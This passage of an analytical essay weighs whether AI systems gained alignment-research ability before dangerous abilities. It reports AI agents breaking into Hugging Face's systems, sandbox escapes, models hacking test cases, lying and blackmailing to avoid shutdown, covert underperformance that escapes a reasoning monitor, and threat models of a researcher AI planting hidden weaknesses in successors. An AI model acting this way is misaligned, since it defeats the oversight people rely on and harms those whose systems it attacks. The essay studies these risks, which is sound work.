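The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran their experiments competently but produced poor research. The original authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's 1-to-6 scale, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and often resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside its model, found that they did not help and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

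An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they could not establish this because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

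Wen and colleagues had seen similar behavior in their agents and approved of it. Without a fixed workflow, the agents ran quick tests first and went on to full training only if the results were promising. This probably works well when there is a metric, because an agent that wrongly drops one idea can try many others and see which scores best. In an open-ended project, there may be only one or two ideas worth pursuing. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

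Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The standard was also high, and an agent could fall short of it and still do useful work. When NeurIPS tested its own reviewing, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. The graders found a few minor results interesting, including one that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly. But scores of 1 and 2 are hard to explain by bad luck, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when given one of the two questions. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

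Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention a system by the company Sakana that submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that a leading language-processing conference had accepted a paper by its system, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give such acceptances little weight, because reviewers are overstretched and a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. The acceptances suggest that AI systems can sometimes complete a project that reviewers think worth publishing, but none of these studies shows that they can do so reliably on a question that somebody else needs answered.

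### Producing new concepts and research directions

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents at a late stage of automation to come up with ideas such as weak-to-strong supervision and metrics such as the performance gap recovered. People came up with both in 2023. The agents that later scored 0.97 were looking for methods to solve a problem that somebody had already defined.

It is less clear whether agents need human direction inside such a problem. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97. But Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea performed about as well as 30 that did not.

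One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents were already getting human ideas from the literature. Every run began with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell by nearly nine percentage points, although they tried this only once. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published approach.

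Agents can produce less familiar methods when asked. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough, the novelty score of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64. The human ideas scored 36. In a separate behavioural audit, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy than the ordinary one, while a more novel method for power seeking did much better. In both cases, the agents were finding new remedies for a failure that people had already identified and learned to measure.

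Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the weak-to-strong study in his newsletter that machines able to propose their own research directions would take over "the only meaningful role a human played in this research" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 454*). But people also chose the problem, built a test that was fairly hard to cheat on, and threw out the entries that cheated anyway. Anthropic itself thinks the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

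High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that coding agents at OpenAI produced in August 2026. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, since an important decision stated in one sentence can lead to thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

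### Judging whether a successor is safe

The early version of Opus 4.8 shows how this job differs from improving a metric. Sonnet 5 raised that model's score to 65%. Before deploying the retrained model, somebody would still have to decide whether the audit covers the failures that matter, whether the model would behave the same way in real use, and whether further training would undo the improvement. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of further training. They also note that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, in which case the agents have no score to improve.

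In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents supply much of the evidence and people make the overall judgement. The studies by Wen, Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues all fit this description. None of these researchers asked an agent to decide whether a new frontier model was safe, so their studies provide no evidence about whether AI systems can do this job.

Pachocki thinks checking alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves, because researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a trained model will behave in new situations. OpenAI has mainly done this checking by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Checking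 may therefore become harder as the systems meant to help with it improve.

By late 2026, AI systems could do the first two of the five jobs. They could do the engineering of a research project, and they could improve a well-designed metric faster and more cheaply than people, as long as someone caught the cheating. They had not shown that they could reliably carry out an open-ended project, open up a new research direction or judge a successor. Their abilities were enough to help with alignment research, and probably to speed up the parts with good metrics, but fell well short of an alignment MVP. A plan that needs help with experiments and metrics would require a harmless system that can do the first two jobs, while a plan that needs an alignment MVP would require a harmless system that can do all five.

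## What counts as a dangerous task, and which abilities came first

People call very different tasks dangerous. OpenAI lists phishing and scams under human misuse, along with helping people who want to do harm on a new scale. It lists systems that undermine human control separately, under misaligned AI. Alignment research might need less ability than one of these tasks and more than another, so it helps to separate three standards of danger.

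- Misuse: a task is dangerous if a system that can do it would give a malicious person substantial help in doing severe harm.
- Autonomous harm: a task is dangerous if a misaligned system could do severe harm by performing it, with no malicious person involved.
- Permanent loss of control: a task is dangerous if performing it would let a system escape human control for good.

Each standard also needs a level of severity. OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could cause severe harm under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Breaking into one company's computers would usually fall far short of that, while disabling a country's power grid might reach it.

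The misuse standard covers the most tasks. A system that could permanently escape human control could probably do severe harm along the way, and a system that could do severe harm alone could also do it for a criminal. The reverse isn't true, since a chatbot that explains to a novice why a virus culture died might help that person make a weapon but couldn't hurt anybody by itself.

### How one task can settle the question

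The claim that Elverlin doubted is false if AI could do even one dangerous task before it could do alignment research. In August 2022, InstructGPT could presumably write a scam email, but none of OpenAI's models was good enough for the research that Leike, Schulman and Wu had in mind. If something as minor as a scam email counts as dangerous, the claim was already false.

This counterexample would matter little to anyone worried about catastrophe, but it shows that the claim depends heavily on which dangerous task is easiest. A defender of the claim under the misuse standard has to show that research takes less ability than the easiest kind of help that would matter to a would-be mass murderer. Under the loss-of-control standard, research only has to take less ability than defeating everybody who would try to shut the system down.

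Whether the claim holds also depends on what "alignment research" includes. A system that can carry out severe cyberattacks and run alignment experiments, but cannot judge its successor, is an exception only if the term covers everything an alignment MVP must do.

### Misuse in biology

In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. High is the lower of the two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, below Critical. In biology, it means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this and applied the label as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause such harm, but thought releasing it without safeguards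 would have been deeply irresponsible.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI was still relying on indirect evidence. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the main obstacles for novices is probably learning to work in a laboratory, which includes picking up practical knowledge that experienced people seldom write down. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. One had 322 questions about virology experiments. Each question listed several statements, and the model got credit only if it picked all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists averaged 22%, and Astra scored 56%.

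Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests, but on one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That test covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Astra scored 63% before the adjustment and 90% after it, compared with an expert baseline of 80%. The adjustment is sensible for estimating an upper bound, since a refusal may hide knowledge, but it does not show that Astra knew the answers. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are now too easy to be informative. It says that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

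Hong and colleagues published such a study in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models on laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology workflow. About 5% of the people with AI completed the whole workflow, which was the primary endpoint, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

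This trial comes much closer than a written test to measuring what the High label describes, and its models were of roughly the same generation as ChatGPT agent. But 5% of a group that size is only four people, so the trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the success rate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is still unclear whether current systems help novices much.

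Anthropic has its own two levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons. Whether a model counts as reaching a level can therefore depend on the edition of the policy as well as on the model.

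OpenAI draws a similar line with its Critical level in biology, which is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without people. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests for this level. In one, Astra had to predict how single changes to a human protein would affect its function. It scored 0.40, below the provisional threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

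Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That does not show how much the scientists could have done without Claude.

### Misuse in cybersecurity

The evidence of dangerous ability is much stronger in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that label was also a precaution. Seven months later it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets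 when given only a high-level goal.

Astra's Critical rating was at first a precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, after more testing, the company believed that Astra met the threshold.

Some of the strongest evidence came from laboratory tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the goal of compromising it. They supervised the work for safety but offered no ideas. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. Astra also produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

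Irregular, a security company, tested Astra before its release on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both conditions for Critical mention hardened systems, so OpenAI's conclusion depends heavily on what its own experts found and on what they count as hardened. The Critical rating still involves judgement, but it has much more evidence behind it than a rating applied only because OpenAI could not rule out that level of capability.

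The required success rate also matters. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. For an attacker who can keep trying, nine out of ten is the more relevant figure.

Cyber ability has kept growing since September. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Rediscovering published flaws is easier than finding unknown ones, because the model's training data may have described some of them. But an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches for new flaws.

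### Harm by a system acting alone

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to protect against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Both dangers require much the same ability. A model that can complete an attack without a person guiding each step could do so without a malicious user if something else led it to start. The Critical rating is therefore evidence under the autonomous-harm standard as well as the misuse standard. The High rating in biology is evidence only under the misuse standard, because it concerns a novice who still does the laboratory work.

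The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this kind of ability on a cyber range, a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended network. Taking over one company's network would also usually not cause severe harm.

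In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so this is direct evidence that AI systems can break into a real organisation without a malicious user. However, the damage fell far short of the framework's definition of severe, and a power grid or a bank would probably have had stronger defences.

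Pachocki notes that the agents did keep to one limit and did not try to manipulate people. He expects the boundary between misuse and autonomous misaligned action to blur, because an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator intended.

The incident also raises the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the break-in and Astra's cyber ability as two separate signs of growing risk, and Astra took no part in the break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, although it was the more capable attacker.

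Anthropic's results follow the same pattern. Help Net Security describes tests of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, even though Anthropic calls the later model its most capable for cybersecurity engineering. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most earlier models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

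These improvements are good news for safety, but they do not show whether alignment research is easier than dangerous tasks, because Astra can still attack a browser even though it showed restraint in a test.

### Escaping human control for good

These evaluators test abilities that a system might need to escape human control permanently, and argue from the results about whether it could. None has reported testing permanent escape directly, and such a test would be hard to design because a fully convincing success would be the disaster itself.

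One such ability is improving AI systems, because people might no longer be able to contain a system that could make itself much more capable. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. Another is avoiding detection. AISI found that Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

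OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its abilities by instructing it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra did this only under instruction, and OpenAI has not reported that it does so by choice. Even so, the result weakens any finding that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold, including OpenAI's findings in biology.

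Anthropic's August *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. The report acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes or may change suddenly with scale. In November, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

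The risk of a model escaping permanently could be low because the model cannot escape, because it would not try, or because people would stop it. Only the first reason means that the model lacks the ability. Of Anthropic's three claims, only the one about covert capabilities is about ability.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, treats permanent loss of control as a danger of future systems. OpenAI argues that a system vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned, and that developers should therefore limit how far AI exceeds people. It does not claim that any current model is close to that point. As far as published evidence goes, no existing system can permanently escape human control, though no test has shown this.

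### The order in which the abilities arrived

| Date | Danger | Research |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI labels ChatGPT agent High in biology, as a precaution (misuse) | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI labels GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, as a precaution (misuse) | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes AISI's simulated network attack (autonomous, below severe harm) | Wen and colleagues' agents raise the weak-to-strong score from 0.23 to 0.97 |
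| June 2026 | Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (misuse) | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (autonomous, below severe harm) | Kirgis and colleagues' agents do all the engineering for two projects, but graders reject the papers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity (misuse and autonomous harm) | OpenAI declares that it has an automated research intern |
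| End of November 2026 | No published finding that a system could escape control for good | No system shown to do everything an alignment MVP must do |

The more modest kind of research consists of running experiments and improving a metric. Compared with this kind, dangerous abilities came first under the misuse standard, if OpenAI's labels are right. OpenAI applied its biology label nine months before the weak-to-strong result and its cybersecurity label two months before it. But a sceptic who requires measured evidence that models help novices in biology still doesn't have it, and would conclude that research came first.

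Under the autonomous-harm standard, which ability came first depends on how severe the harm has to be. AI systems learned to break into organisations on their own at about the same time as they learned to improve alignment metrics. AISI's result and the weak-to-strong result both came in April, and the Hugging Face break-in and the study by Kirgis and colleagues both came in July. If the harm has to be severe, the best marker is Astra's Critical rating. It came five months after the weak-to-strong result, so research came first by a short margin.

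Under the loss-of-control standard, the ability to do modest research clearly came first. AI systems have been running experiments and improving metrics for months, and there is no published evidence that any of them could escape permanently. This version of OpenAI's hope has held up best, and it is close to what Carlsmith means by a "sweet spot".

The record is much worse for an alignment MVP. By the end of November, no system had shown that it could do all of that work, but OpenAI had already rated one Critical in cybersecurity. The dangerous ability therefore came first under both the misuse and autonomous-harm standards. Under the loss-of-control standard, neither ability has arrived, so we can't tell from the record which will come first.

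Astra is therefore probably a counterexample to the claim that Elverlin doubted, if "alignment research" means the work of an alignment MVP and severe cyberattacks count as dangerous tasks. The weakest part of this argument is that nobody has published a full test of Astra on an alignment MVP's work. The available evidence suggests that Astra could not do that work, since people at OpenAI were still setting the research priorities and judging which results to pursue in September. Such a counterexample does not rule out a gap.

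### Why the dates are weak evidence of difficulty

An ability can arrive early because it is easy or because developers worked hard on it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but that it gives this lower priority because automated alignment research and AI that improves AI seem more urgent. If mathematical research arrives late, that may partly reflect OpenAI's choice. This explanation works less well if alignment research arrives late, because OpenAI has chosen to prioritise it. Hacking may have come early partly because companies train their models very heavily on programming, which customers pay for, and much of that skill probably carries over to finding flaws in software.

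Abilities can improve unevenly from one model to the next. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did hardly any better on two of OpenAI's four tests for Critical ability in biology. Astra scored 0.528 on predicting which altered versions of a virus shell would assemble properly, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. Cyberattacks may be easier than biological design, but the difference could also come from what OpenAI trained the models to do.

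The dates also come from different kinds of evidence. A company applies a precautionary label when it cannot rule out an ability, usually by the day it releases a model. Researchers report a success in alignment research only after a system has done the work, often months after the model came out. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the ability they reported in April had existed for at least two months. If that ability is dated from February, OpenAI's first High label in cybersecurity no longer comes before it. A table that dates dangerous abilities by precautionary labels and research abilities by reported results will tend to put the dangerous ones first, even if both arrive at the same time.

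Testing both abilities in one model would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI did something like this when it gave Astra real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The test includes six alignment auditing tasks, in which the model must find misbehaviour or faulty training environments in past experiments without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78% overall, which is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability in self-improvement, although the model was Critical in cybersecurity.

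This fits the view that cyberattacks take less ability than high-level research, but the two ratings are on different scales. OpenAI could have made High self-improvement harder or easier to reach than Critical cyberattacks. It also does not publish a separate score for the six alignment tasks. A better test would set the required success rates in advance and involve equal effort to get the model to do each kind of work well.

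## Reasons to expect alignment research to need less ability

Since the dates are weak evidence, the case that alignment research needs less ability than dangerous tasks depends mostly on what each kind of task requires of a system. Leike has made most of that case. He defended OpenAI's plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), in two podcast interviews in 2023 and, after moving to Anthropic, in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Some of his reasons concern what a system can do, while others concern how it tends to behave or how easily people could contain it. The latter can make the plan safer without making alignment research easier than a dangerous task.

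### Human-level ability in a few fields

In August 2022, OpenAI expected its research systems to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. Leike explained the comparison with general-purpose systems in December, writing that an automated alignment researcher would have to be better than people in only a few fields and would not need to understand biology, physics or human society very well. OpenAI would probably start from a language model that did understand these subjects, he wrote, but it could damage that knowledge as a precaution.

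Narrowing a system in this way would help more against some dangers than others. Research on language models rarely requires virology, so a developer could remove a model's knowledge of pathogens and probably lose little. Removing the ability to find flaws in software would be much harder, because a research assistant has to write and debug code. The evidence of dangerous ability is also strongest in cybersecurity.

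Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP. He thinks the MVP is probably much easier, since he expects superintelligence to create problems of its own. But he grants that someone could reasonably think most of the difficulty already arises with systems as capable as top human experts.

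Leike agreed that the target should be modest. In a 2023 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Wiblin that he wanted to align a system about as smart as the smartest alignment researchers, and that he was not picturing "vastly powerful systems".

Mowshowitz makes the main objection, that a human-level alignment researcher would be a general intelligence anyway. Events since 2022 mostly support his view that such a researcher wouldn't be narrow. Kirgis, Wen, Chen and their colleagues tested research agents that all ran on general-purpose models. This doesn't show that a narrow researcher is impossible, but developers have so far got their research help from general models, which have other abilities too.

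### Knowledge of human values, and agency

Leike wrote that a few years before 2022, the most likely route to AGI seemed to be training agents from scratch in games. Such agents would have learned to survive and win but known little about what people care about, so developers would have had to teach them about human society before starting to align them. Language models had already learned a lot about human preferences from text, and they did not pursue goals of their own by default.

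They were also "surprisingly easy to train to behave more nicely". InstructGPT had needed only about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough that people could have rated every episode by hand.

However, a model can know what people value without acting on it. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task, and they use it to turn language models into agents. Leike acknowledged in January 2026 that nobody could have known in advance whether models would stay aligned under this training. Some of the early results worried him, and in 2025 he wrote an internal memo about the issue at Anthropic. He reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations and that its o3 "lies a lot". Most of these early models would blackmail people to avoid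 being discontinued.

Leike wrote that the memo "didn't age well". His best evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI system puts a model into a tempting situation and tries to make it misbehave, and another judges the result. In one scenario, the model will soon be shut down unless it harms people. Leike reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on these audits than models released four months earlier, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Anthropic had added some training examples aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

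A model might score well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests. The final model was less suspicious and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He calls the audits very imperfect, but the best measure available.

Other assessments from the period are mixed. Gleave (2025) writes in *AI in 2025* that coding agents advanced dramatically that year while deception and other misalignment became more visible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. OpenAI's agents broke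 into Hugging Face a few months later, which fits that last view best.

So agentic training brought back some of the problems that language models had seemed to avoid, but developers then reduced them more easily than Leike had feared. This makes it more plausible that a laboratory could align a research assistant. But it is evidence about how models behave, and we can learn little from it about what they can do. Leike writes in a footnote that it would also be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart and agentic.

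### Text, code and isolation

Leike wrote in December 2022 that a research system would not need an internet connection, contact with many people or permission to run arbitrary code. He expected these limits to add some safety for a while, though he did not think they would stop a very smart system that wanted to escape.

Leike's example of a system that would be both useful and fairly safe was a theorem prover. Given a mathematical statement, it produces a proof or a counterexample, and a simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the prover. It could speed up any alignment research that uses formal mathematics. Leike saw another benefit in that it could help find security vulnerabilities in programs. But an attacker could use it for the same purpose, so even this system might not be harmless under the misuse standard.

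He was right that much of the work could be done in text and code. In January 2026 he reported that Claude was writing almost all of the research code. A year earlier, people had still written most of it by hand. Claude could also run standard evaluations and fine-tuning mostly on its own, and it did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

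There is less support for the limits. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had full web access and ran hundreds of experiments on rented machines. Open web access may not be essential, since a developer could give an isolated system a prepared survey of the literature, like the one Chen and colleagues' agents started with. But an agent can't run machine-learning experiments without running code. Leike also saw a drawback to forbidding people to run a system's code before they had reviewed it. He thought rewriting the code might then be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

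Isolation also leaves a system's ability unchanged. It only keeps the system away from things it could damage, and it fails if the system gets out, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems while they were supposed to be taking a test. Nor does it protect against a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere. Isolation is therefore a reason to expect less harm from a misaligned AI researcher, as long as the isolation holds, but it isn't evidence that research takes less ability than hacking.

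### Short tasks instead of long-term goals

Research can take years, but Leike thought no single system would need to pursue a goal for that long. He explained this to Daniel Filan in July 2023, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. A laboratory that had just finished a paper could show it to a system and ask which experiments to try next. The system would only have to do well over its next few thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). Writing the code for an experiment and interpreting the results could be separate tasks. People could then combine many such tasks into a research project.

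Filan saw a tension between this and Leike's aim of automating 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. He said that deciding what to do next seems to require keeping the big picture in mind, such as which project would do most to solve alignment within four years. Leike replied that people could put the broader goals into the prompt. He also said that training would not have to wait four years to see whether a suggestion worked, because a person could judge right away whether it looked like a good direction.

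He compared this with OpenAI's work on mathematics, where people rated each step of a solution and training rewarded good steps instead of correct final answers. He was unsure whether such methods could compete with training on final results alone. But he did not think an alignment researcher had to be as capable as possible, because it would not have to compete with other products and the main alternative was hiring more people, which is slow.

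Carlsmith makes a similar argument about scheming. A scheming system has to plan, understand its situation well and want something in the long term. The field of alignment may have a long-term aim, but a system that works on interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside a model) may not need one, or much knowledge of the world outside its project. Carlsmith suggests developers might be able to separate the components of dangerous agency and leave some out. He also mentions the opposing view, which he calls "if science then scheming", that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top human experts would scheme by default. He replies briefly that this view implies strong predictions about what science a system can do without scheming. The work of the agents of 2026 has not tested those predictions, because it was not at the level of top human experts.

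Since 2023, developers have been moving towards longer tasks. OpenAI now measures its agents on work that would take a person four to eight hours, and Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a whole project and six days. One reason is that people who split up a project have to decide how the pieces fit together, which takes up the human time they hoped to save. Leike also wrote in 2022 that the system would not need a persistent memory. But GPT-6 Astra did much better on unfamiliar games when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning, so a system without memory may be much less capable, although this may not hold for research.

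People can also split dangerous tasks. A criminal could ask one system to search for a flaw, another to write the attack and a third to disguise it, and none of them would need a long-term goal. So splitting does not make research easier relative to misuse. Splitting matters more when the danger is a misaligned system acting alone, because that system would need some reason to start an attack and carry it through. A research system with no long-term goals might have the necessary skills and never use them for an attack.

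### Adding to a young field or overpowering humanity

Alignment is a young field, and Leike thought work on its unsettled basic questions could have a very large effect. He told Filan that the problem was still "vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed about the most promising directions. In his December post he wrote that better priorities alone could make OpenAI's alignment work much more effective, even if people still did all the engineering. Setting priorities is also the task he would be least willing to trust to an AI unless he was confident it was aligned.

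Taking control from humanity looks much harder than contributing usefully to alignment research. Companies, governments and security teams would respond to an attack, and a public failure would warn everybody, so an AI system would need a high chance of success before an attempt was worth making. Alignment research has no opponent to respond, and a failed experiment usually does little harm.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the superalignment team made a related comparison with nanotechnology, after another reader brought up an alternative associated with MIRI. In that plan, people build an AI that is superhuman at some kinds of engineering and use it to stop others from building AGI, perhaps by safely destroying large computing clusters. The reader who brought it up thought it would be safer for an AI to think about physical engineering than about deception and its developers' blind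 spots.

The commenter replied that alignment research seemed far safer than very difficult engineering such as nanotechnology. In the commenter's view, an AI doing this research only has to make existing alignment work obsolete, which a human-level system might manage, while the engineering would take a vastly superhuman one. The commenter expected this difference in intelligence to matter more than keeping the system ignorant of dangerous subjects. The commenter also thought it was no coincidence that people work on alignment instead of trying to develop that kind of power themselves.

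This comparison makes a good case that alignment research is easier than nanotechnology, but a dangerous system might not need nanotechnology. It could attack existing computers or persuade people to act for it. The argument also depends on human-level research being enough. One guess, from a later comment in the same discussion, was that the plan would eventually have to speed up human researchers by 10 to 100 times, which would probably require AI systems to run with considerable autonomy for long stretches.

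The field's youth is a weaker reason than it appears. It may be easy to add something to a young field and still very hard to add enough to align the next system. Leike also told Filan that the lack of agreement among experts was good evidence that the problem was hard.

The plan might also put the AI where people would resist it least. Leike pointed out that automated alignment research would influence how developers build the next generation of AI systems, which makes it "a path for AI systems to try to gain power over humans". A research system could leave a hidden weakness in its successor, which would take much less ability than openly fighting everyone who might try to shut it down. The system would still have to get its work past the people checking it.

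### Carlsmith's argument from loss of control

Carlsmith expects that AI systems able to cause a loss of control could also do an alignment MVP's research, partly because, he argues, rogue systems would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. A system that took over and then built a smarter one would have to make sure that the new one shared its goals. Carlsmith concludes that somebody would probably have had systems able to serve as alignment MVPs for at least some time before a loss of control.

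A system's eventual need to align its successors doesn't show that it could do so when it took control. It might take control first and work on alignment afterwards, with far more computing power and nobody trying to stop it. It might run more copies of itself and put off building anything smarter. It might also try to align a successor and fail, which Carlsmith notes would be no comfort to people. It is still plausible that a system able to take control could also do alignment research, because defeating organised human opposition would probably require a wide range of abilities. But abilities are uneven, and a system might take control mainly through hacking and persuasion.

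Even if Carlsmith is right, he has shown only that every system that can take control from humanity permanently can also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. That makes the research no harder than takeover. For it to be strictly easier, there must also be a buildable system that can do the research but can't take control. Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that there is one, since everything he says here could be true even if exactly the same systems could do both.

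The period before a loss of control also gives no reason to expect alignment research to need less ability than taking control. A system might be able to do both from the day its training ends, but wait six months for a good opportunity to take control. During those months, its developers would have a system capable of serving as an alignment MVP, as Carlsmith expects, but it would already be capable of taking control.

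His argument also covers only one danger, and doesn't address whether research is harder than designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. Astra could attack hardened computer systems before any AI had shown research ability at the level of top human experts, which is consistent with what Carlsmith expects.

### How dangerous a human-level researcher would be

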